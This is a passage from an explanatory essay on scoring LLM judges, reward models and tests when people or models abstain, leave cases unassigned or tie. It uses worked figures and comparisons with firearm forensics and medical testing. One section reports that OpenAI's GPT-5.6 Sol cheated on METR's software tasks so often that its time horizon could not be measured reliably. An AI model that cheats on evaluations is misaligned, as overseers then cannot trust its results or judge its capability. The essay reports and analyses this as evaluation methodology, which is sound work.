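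The results are modest. On AbstentionBench, TIAR scored better than TruthRL at abstaining correctly on 17 of 31 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, TIAR would win at least that many about 36% of the time. Its accuracy was almost the same as TruthRL's, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that TIAR had the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but in the results section they name only one such category for one of the two models and two for the other. They ran each training setup once, so chance could explain much of the difference.

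A developer can also choose the confidence threshold directly. If the reward for abstaining is r, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below (1 + r)/2. A company that wants its chatbot to answer medical questions only when it is at least 90% likely to be right would set r at 0.8.

### Judging the steps when the outcome is unclear

Sometimes a judge can't tell whether the outcome was right but can assess the steps that led to it. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) applies this to models that answer questions about images. In one example, a user shows the model some unlabelled capsules, which might be vitamins or something dangerous. The model correctly notes that nothing identifies them, then declares them safe and gives advice. Nobody can tell from the image whether the advice is right, but inferring that unlabelled capsules are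 safe is clearly an error.

Their reward model scores the description of the image separately from the judgement of whether the evidence supports a conclusion. They trained it on 3,000 examples, half of them with ambiguous images. Half of all the examples were sound throughout, a quarter had a wrong description, and a quarter had a correct description followed by unwarranted confidence. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on the same examples with only one label each, for the final response.

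They then used each reward model to train a small image model. They report that step-level scoring made the image model abstain considerably more often on ambiguous images, with about the same accuracy on clear ones. In this test, a refusal counted as correct only if the model refused because the image was ambiguous, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. Replies without the required steps received a reward of 0, the lowest available, so the model gained nothing by writing something the reward model couldn't score.

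The approach needs a description that someone can check, and it suits replies that are hard to judge because information is missing. It wouldn't settle the paracetamol reply, because even if every step in that reply is correct, the word "individual" doesn't determine whether it is advice. For the ambiguous test images, Reddy and colleagues kept only those that three LLMs unanimously called ambiguous, which may favour cases that LLMs recognise easily.

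### Passing the verdict to someone else

The company can also send cases with withheld verdicts to another judge. In a cascade, a cheap model judges most items and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested cascades on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. Their cheap judges were two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer, and the classifiers' confidence usually indicated which answers were likely to be wrong.

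Still, the best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers. The judges made the same mistakes. When one classifier was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Cascades did save money, because the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as the classifiers.

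The same study let the judges answer "cannot assess" on many items, but its accuracy figures exclude abstentions. The figures therefore don't show which items the judges declined, or whether they were right to decline them. A company that compares judges should record both before it relies on one to escalate the right cases.

Sending withheld verdicts to people avoids errors that all the models share, but the cost depends on how many verdicts the judge withholds. At the coverage the largest judge in the SCOPE experiments achieved, people would review 457 of every 1,000 MT-Bench pairs but only 65 of every 1,000 RewardBench pairs. At £2 a pair, that would cost £914 or £130. A training run that needs many thousands of verdicts an hour can't wait for people to review even 65 in every 1,000.

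The company can instead have people review a random sample of the withheld replies and use the result to set the reward for the rest. If reviewers call 30 of 100 sampled replies good, the average reward would be 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, with a standard error of about 0.09. Giving every other withheld reply −0.4 removes the average advantage of having a verdict withheld. That reward is still too high for the worst withheld replies and too low for the best, and the company has to repeat the sampling as the chatbot changes. If reviewers also check a random sample of the accepted verdicts, the company can use both samples to reset the judge's threshold, as long as it weights them by how often the judge withholds.

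## Scoring an evaluation that contains unassigned cases

Unassigned cases also complicate reporting the judge's accuracy. Suppose the company tests an LLM judge on 1,000 replies, and people have labelled 900 and left 100 unassigned. The judge must answer "advice" or "not advice" every time. It matches 855 of the 900 settled labels and answers "advice" on 70 of the 100 unassigned replies. The company can correctly report its accuracy as 95.0% if it excludes the unassigned replies, 92.5% if it counts them all as advice, 88.5% if it counts them all as not advice, or 85.5% if it counts every answer on them as wrong.

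### Three treatments of the same hundred replies

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, describe three common treatments of unassigned cases. A team can exclude them, recode them as the negative label, or keep them as a third class. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that this choice determines which question the analysis answers, though teams tend to regard it as tidying the data beforehand. The table adds a fourth treatment, which recodes the cases as positive.

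| Treatment | Calculation | Accuracy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 855/900 | 95.0% | Where people settled on a label, how often does the judge match it? |
| Recode as "not advice" | (855 + 30)/1,000 | 88.5% | If the company sends doubtful replies, how often does the judge make the same decision? |
| Recode as "advice" | (855 + 70)/1,000 | 92.5% | If the company blocks doubtful replies, how often does the judge make the same decision? |
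| Third class | 855/1,000 | 85.5% | How often does the judge give the same answer as people, including "unassigned"? |

The standard error of the first figure is about 0.7 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures is about 13 times that. Testing the judge on more replies would make each figure more precise but would not narrow the gap.

Under third-class scoring, the judge gets no credit for the 100 unassigned replies because it could not answer "unassigned". That is fair if the company wants a judge that can find doubtful replies. If the company only wants yes-or-no verdicts, the 85.5% score penalises the judge for not choosing an option the company never gave it.

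Recoding doubtful replies to a single label favours judges that usually chose that label. This judge gains four points when doubtful replies count as "advice", only because it answered "advice" on most of them. A judge that did equally well on the settled replies but answered "not advice" on 70 of the doubtful ones would gain four points if those replies counted as "not advice". Neither gain shows that a judge handles borderline cases well.

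Recoding unassigned cases as negative can also push a score up or down, depending on how the team worded the criterion. Suppose a rubric awards a point if a reply mentions the risk of ibuprofen and deducts one if it recommends a dangerous dose. If the judge can't assess either criterion and the team records "not met" for both, the reply may miss a point it earned and avoid a deduction it deserved. Rao and Callison-Burch add that this recoding discards the information that the option to abstain was meant to collect.

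### When the excluded score equals the full one

The company may want to know how the judge would do on all 1,000 replies if each had a label. This full score is

full accuracy = c × a_s + (1 − c) × a_u,

where c is the share of replies that people settled, a_s is the judge's accuracy on those and a_u is its accuracy on the rest. The excluded score is a_s alone, so it overstates the full score by (1 − c)(a_s − a_u). Here c is 0.9 and a_s is 95%. If the judge would match half of the labels on the other 100 replies, the full score is 90.5%. The two scores are equal only if the judge is right on 95 of the 100 replies that people found hardest to label.

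A plain average over the labelled cases would probably be close to the average over all cases if the labels were missing completely at random, but labels missing because of abstention usually aren't. Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist requires that condition, although they say in one place that missing at random is typically enough. The requirement is right for a plain average, because if labels are only missing at random, the team still has to reweight the scores.

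For example, suppose half of the 1,000 replies concern doses and half concern interactions between medicines. People settled 495 of the dose replies, of which the judge got 485 right (98.0%), and 405 of the interaction replies, of which it got 370 right (91.4%). Weighting the topics equally gives an accuracy of 94.7% instead of 95.0%. This small correction assumes that the blank interaction replies are no harder than the settled ones, which is doubtful when people left them blank because they were hard.

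Rao and Callison-Burch define the missing labels as the verdicts people would have given if they had not been allowed to abstain. On Soames's or Shapiro's view, a judge that does not match such a verdict has not necessarily made a mistake. A team that reports a full score should therefore describe it as agreement with forced verdicts, or with the policy lead's rulings, rather than simply as the share of replies the judge got right.

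### When the judge can abstain too

The choice gets harder when both the people and the judge can abstain. Suppose the company compares the decisive judge above with a cautious one that may abstain. The cautious judge abstains on 45 settled replies, 15 labelled "advice" and 30 labelled "not advice".

| | 900 settled replies | 100 unassigned replies |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive judge | 855 right, 45 wrong | 70 "advice", 30 "not advice" |
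| Cautious judge | 830 right, 25 wrong, 45 abstentions | 25 "advice", 15 "not advice", 60 abstentions |

The next table scores both judges, applying each treatment to the judge's abstentions as well as to the unassigned labels.

| Scoring | Decisive judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude replies that either side left blank | 95.0% (of 900) | 97.1% (of 855) |
| Recode blanks as "not advice" | 88.5% | 93.5% |
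| Recode blanks as "advice" | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Third class | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| Settled replies only, with abstentions as errors | 95.0% | 92.2% |

The cautious judge scores better under the first four methods and worse under the fifth. Its lead in the first row may exist only because the two judges answered different sets of replies. If 20 of the decisive judge's 45 errors fall on the 45 settled replies that the cautious judge skipped, the decisive judge has 25 errors on the 855 replies that both answered and scores 97.1% on them, the same as the cautious judge. A team comparing selective accuracies should therefore also score the judges on the items that all of them answered.

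*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) tests models on multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and reports three figures instead of a single score: accuracy on the answerable questions, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the overall abstention rate. If we treat settled replies as answerable and unassigned ones as unanswerable, the decisive judge gets 95.0%, 0% and 0%, and the cautious judge gets 92.2%, 60% and 10.5%. The cautious judge is less accurate on settled replies but recognises most of the unassigned ones.

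A judge and the annotators may both leave a case unassigned, but for different reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a judge typically abstains because the text lacks evidence, whereas a person typically abstains because the criterion is ambiguous. In some of the cautious judge's 60 matches, therefore, the judge could have abstained because it needed more of the conversation, and the annotators because they had found a gap in the rule.

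In a worked example of 100 items, a human and a judge each abstain on 20, including 10 on which both abstain. The scores below include Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond what the two would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

| Treatment | Items scored | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 |
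| Recode as negative | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 |
| Third class | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 |

The first two accuracies are similar, but 20 of the 70 matches in the second row involve at least one abstention. In ten of them neither side gave a verdict, and recoding counted those ten as agreement that the criterion was not met.

The third class also requires a decision about how heavily to penalize each kind of mismatch. In the 60.0% accuracy, a "met" against a "can't assess" counts as heavily as a "met" against a "not met". If the first kind carries half the penalty, the accuracy rises to 70.0%, because 20 of the 40 mismatches involve one abstention. The same rule would raise the decisive judge's score from 85.5% to 90.5%. Rao and Callison-Burch ask teams to publish these penalties, since readers can't otherwise see that anyone chose them.

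### What published evaluations do

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators and found that some excluded ties, refusals, invalid outputs and reports of insufficient information, while others counted them under one of the ordinary labels. The papers almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. The paper on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because it reports agreement between judges and people with and without ties. RAGAS, a tool for grading answers based on retrieved documents, mentions insufficient information in its prompts but doesn't report it as an outcome.

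The audit is a guide to common practice but doesn't measure it. Its table records each paper's type of judgement and statistics but not how the paper treated abstentions, so readers can't turn "almost never" into a count. Only three of the 24 papers dealt mainly with yes-or-no verdicts, where researchers are most tempted to recode an abstention as "no".

*AbstentionBench* handles unclear answers in two ways. A judge model marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect". On most datasets, the researchers dropped any item on which the judge returned something else. On the mathematics and science datasets, they told the judge to answer "incorrect" in unclear cases to reduce invalid outputs. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are clearly correct, 200 clearly incorrect and 100 unclear to the judge. It would score 77.8% if the judge returned invalid outputs for the unclear ones, and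 70.0% if it marked them incorrect. Unclear answers may be rare in practice, but they could make accuracy hard to compare between the two groups of datasets.

Giving half credit for ties is common in tests of reward models. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a reward model that scores each response separately, so two responses can get the same score. They count a tie as half a correct answer, which is the expected accuracy of breaking ties at random. The largest version of their model tied on 8.2% of pairs on average. Scoring each response eight times and averaging the scores cut the tie rate to 0.47%.

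Half credit for ties affects how we should read the improvement Song and colleagues report. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, accuracy rose from 74.6% with one score per response to 77.7% with eight. With one score, the model tied on 9.0% of pairs, so half credit contributed 4.5 points of the 74.6%. Its accuracy on the pairs it decided was about 77.0% with one score and 77.8% with eight, so most of the gain came from deciding pairs that had been ties. Reporting the tie rate, as Song and colleagues do, lets readers work this out.

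*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) excludes abstentions and reports how many there were. It tests whether judges that score answers to questions about images use all the information they are given. The researchers removed or swapped the image or the question and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. Because a judge with no image may have no basis for a score, they repeated the test with three judges and an "N/A" option, and left out the N/A answers.

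| Judge | Share excluded as N/A | Missing-input tests, without and with N/A | Overall score, without and with N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17.2% | 0.223, 0.153 | 0.612, 0.595 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.1% | 0.377, 0.176 | 0.660, 0.607 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 6.5% | 0.308, 0.176 | 0.647, 0.605 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the overall scores barely change, which supports their original method. But the overall score averages nine tests, and on the three with missing inputs Qwen3-VL's score fell by more than half. Much of that fall is probably due to excluding the "N/A" answers. "N/A" is the right response when the image is missing, so excluding it removes the judge's successes and keeps the cases in which it scored an answer it couldn't check. If the researchers had counted each N/A on a missing-input test as a full fall in the score, the judges would have looked better with the option to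 answer N/A than these figures suggest.

All of these treatments assume the team can tell which outputs are abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) coded the same replies in two ways, once with a grader that interpreted them and once with a rule that counted only explicit declarations. For one model, the grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions and the rule classed 1%. The study covers modest-sized open models answering short factual questions, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. It recommends reporting how abstentions were coded and checking important comparisons with a second coding.

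Graders with nearly the same accuracy can also produce different abstention rates. *AbstentionBench* compared three judge models with human labels, and all three were right about 88% or 89% of the time. The chosen judge, a small Llama model, found 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the cases it flagged were real abstentions, so it would report about 97 for every 100 real ones. The same calculation gives about 80 for each of the other two.

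### When the tester disputes the run itself

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR published an estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat, and that it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

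R&D World gives the three results.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The dispute is about how to score these runs. METR had a rule for them, and nobody declined to label them. The arithmetic is still the same as for unassigned cases, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks, succeeding honestly in two, failing honestly in three and cheating in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards those runs and 70% if they count as successes. Only the last figure is above 50%, so the scoring rule determines whether the estimated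 horizon is longer or shorter than those tasks.

Discarding the runs is not neutral when they cluster in certain tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that discarding them removed data from some of the most informative tasks. This is why the interval for the middle estimate is so wide. The figure of more than 270 hours has a different problem, because it lies far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

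Each treatment is still useful for some purpose. A company deciding whether to give the model a day's unsupervised work needs the first figure, since a run that breaks the rules is no use to it. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried honestly would want an estimate somewhere between the first and the last. METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement, which was more informative than publishing only the 11.3 hours from its usual rule.

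### Inconclusive results in forensics and medicine

Firearm examiners compare the marks on fired cartridge cases and may conclude that the cases came from the same gun, that they came from different guns, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Researchers who know which gun fired each case can use the cases to test examiners. The results form a 3 by 2 table, with a row for each possible conclusion and a column for each possible truth (same gun or different guns).

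| Examiner's answer | 1,000 pairs from the same gun | 1,000 pairs from different guns |
|---|---|---|
| "Same gun" | 970 | 10 |
| Inconclusive | 20 | 390 |
| "Different guns" | 10 | 600 |

The false positive rate is the share of pairs from different guns that examiners attribute to the same gun. It is 10/1,000, or 1.0%, if inconclusive answers stay in the total, and 10/610, or 1.6%, if they don't. If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, the overall error rate on these pairs is 40%. Keeping inconclusive answers in the total without counting them as errors would let examiners reach a rate of zero by answering "inconclusive" on every hard pair.

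The table also shows that inconclusive answers are 19.5 times as common for pairs from different guns as for pairs from the same gun, so an inconclusive answer is evidence that the guns were different. A two-way table would lose this information, as would a report that gave only the total of 410 inconclusive answers.

Medical tests add a second complication because they have two error rates, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose 200 people have the disease, of whom 160 test positive, 20 negative and 20 inconclusive. Of 800 people without it, 40 test positive, 700 negative and 60 inconclusive.

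| Inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| Counted as positive | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Counted as negative | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Counted as wrong for everyone | 80.0% | 87.5% |

Excluding the inconclusive results gives nearly the best figure in both columns, but a clinic that has to call each of those 80 people positive or negative by a fixed rule can't achieve both. A clinic that follows up every inconclusive result would use the second row for this test, then add the cost of the follow-up. For the same reason, the medicine company should report separately how often it passes a reply that gives advice and how often it blocks one that doesn't.

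In these fields, someone can look up the right answer for each inconclusive result, because the researcher knows which gun fired each cartridge and a biopsy may show whether a patient had the disease. For the paracetamol reply, the medicine company may have only its policy lead's ruling.

### A reporting procedure

Several of the eleven points in Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist concern abstentions, and a team can turn them into a short procedure. The figures are for the decisive judge unless stated otherwise.

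1. State which answers people and the judge could give, and how the team recognised an abstention, a tie and an invalid output. If a model did the recognising, have people check a sample.
2. Publish the counts in a table of people's labels against the judge's answers, with a row and a column for abstentions. Readers can then calculate any score they prefer.
3. Give coverage beside accuracy, with separate figures for people and the judge. People settled 90% of the replies and the judge answered all of them. The cautious judge answered 89.5%, and only 85.5% of replies had a verdict from both sides.
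4. Report the score under every treatment, and choose the main one before seeing any of them. The main one should match what the company will do with doubtful replies. If it will block them, it should recode them as "advice".
5. Give the best and worst cases. The judge can't be right on fewer than 855 of the 1,000 replies or on more than 955, so its full accuracy is between 85.5% and 95.5%. The cautious judge's range is 83.0% to 97.5%. The width of each range is the share of replies that lack a verdict from at least one side.
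6. Check where the abstentions fall, by topic, by annotator and by type of reply, and compare the judge's accuracy in each group.

The procedure can fail at the fourth step if the company has no policy for doubtful replies, because it then has no reason to prefer one treatment over another. In that case, the company can report the range and say that the policy is undecided. The range from the fifth step is always correct but often too wide to be useful. For example, the two judges' ranges overlap almost entirely, so the company can't tell from them which judge is better.

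A small sample of rulings can narrow the range. Suppose the policy lead rules on 25 of the 100 unassigned replies, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's answers. This would take her 50 minutes at two minutes a reply. If the judge matches 15 of her rulings, the company can estimate that it would match about 60 of the 100, which gives a full accuracy of 91.5%. The standard error from sampling the unassigned replies is about 0.9 points. If she leaves some of the 25 unassigned as well, the company should assume that the same share of the 100 would stay unassigned. With five left open, for example, about 20 of the 1,000 replies would still have no label, which would add a range of about two points to the estimate.

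The sample also tests the excluded score. A judge that matches 95% of the settled labels and 60% of the sampled rulings is worse on the replies that people left blank, so the company shouldn't use 95% to describe the judge's performance on all the chatbot's replies. The company should draw a new sample when it changes the rule, the judge or the chatbot. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a drifting abstention rate is often the first visible sign that a prompt has become unstable or that the data have changed, and a team can notice the drift only if it records the rate.
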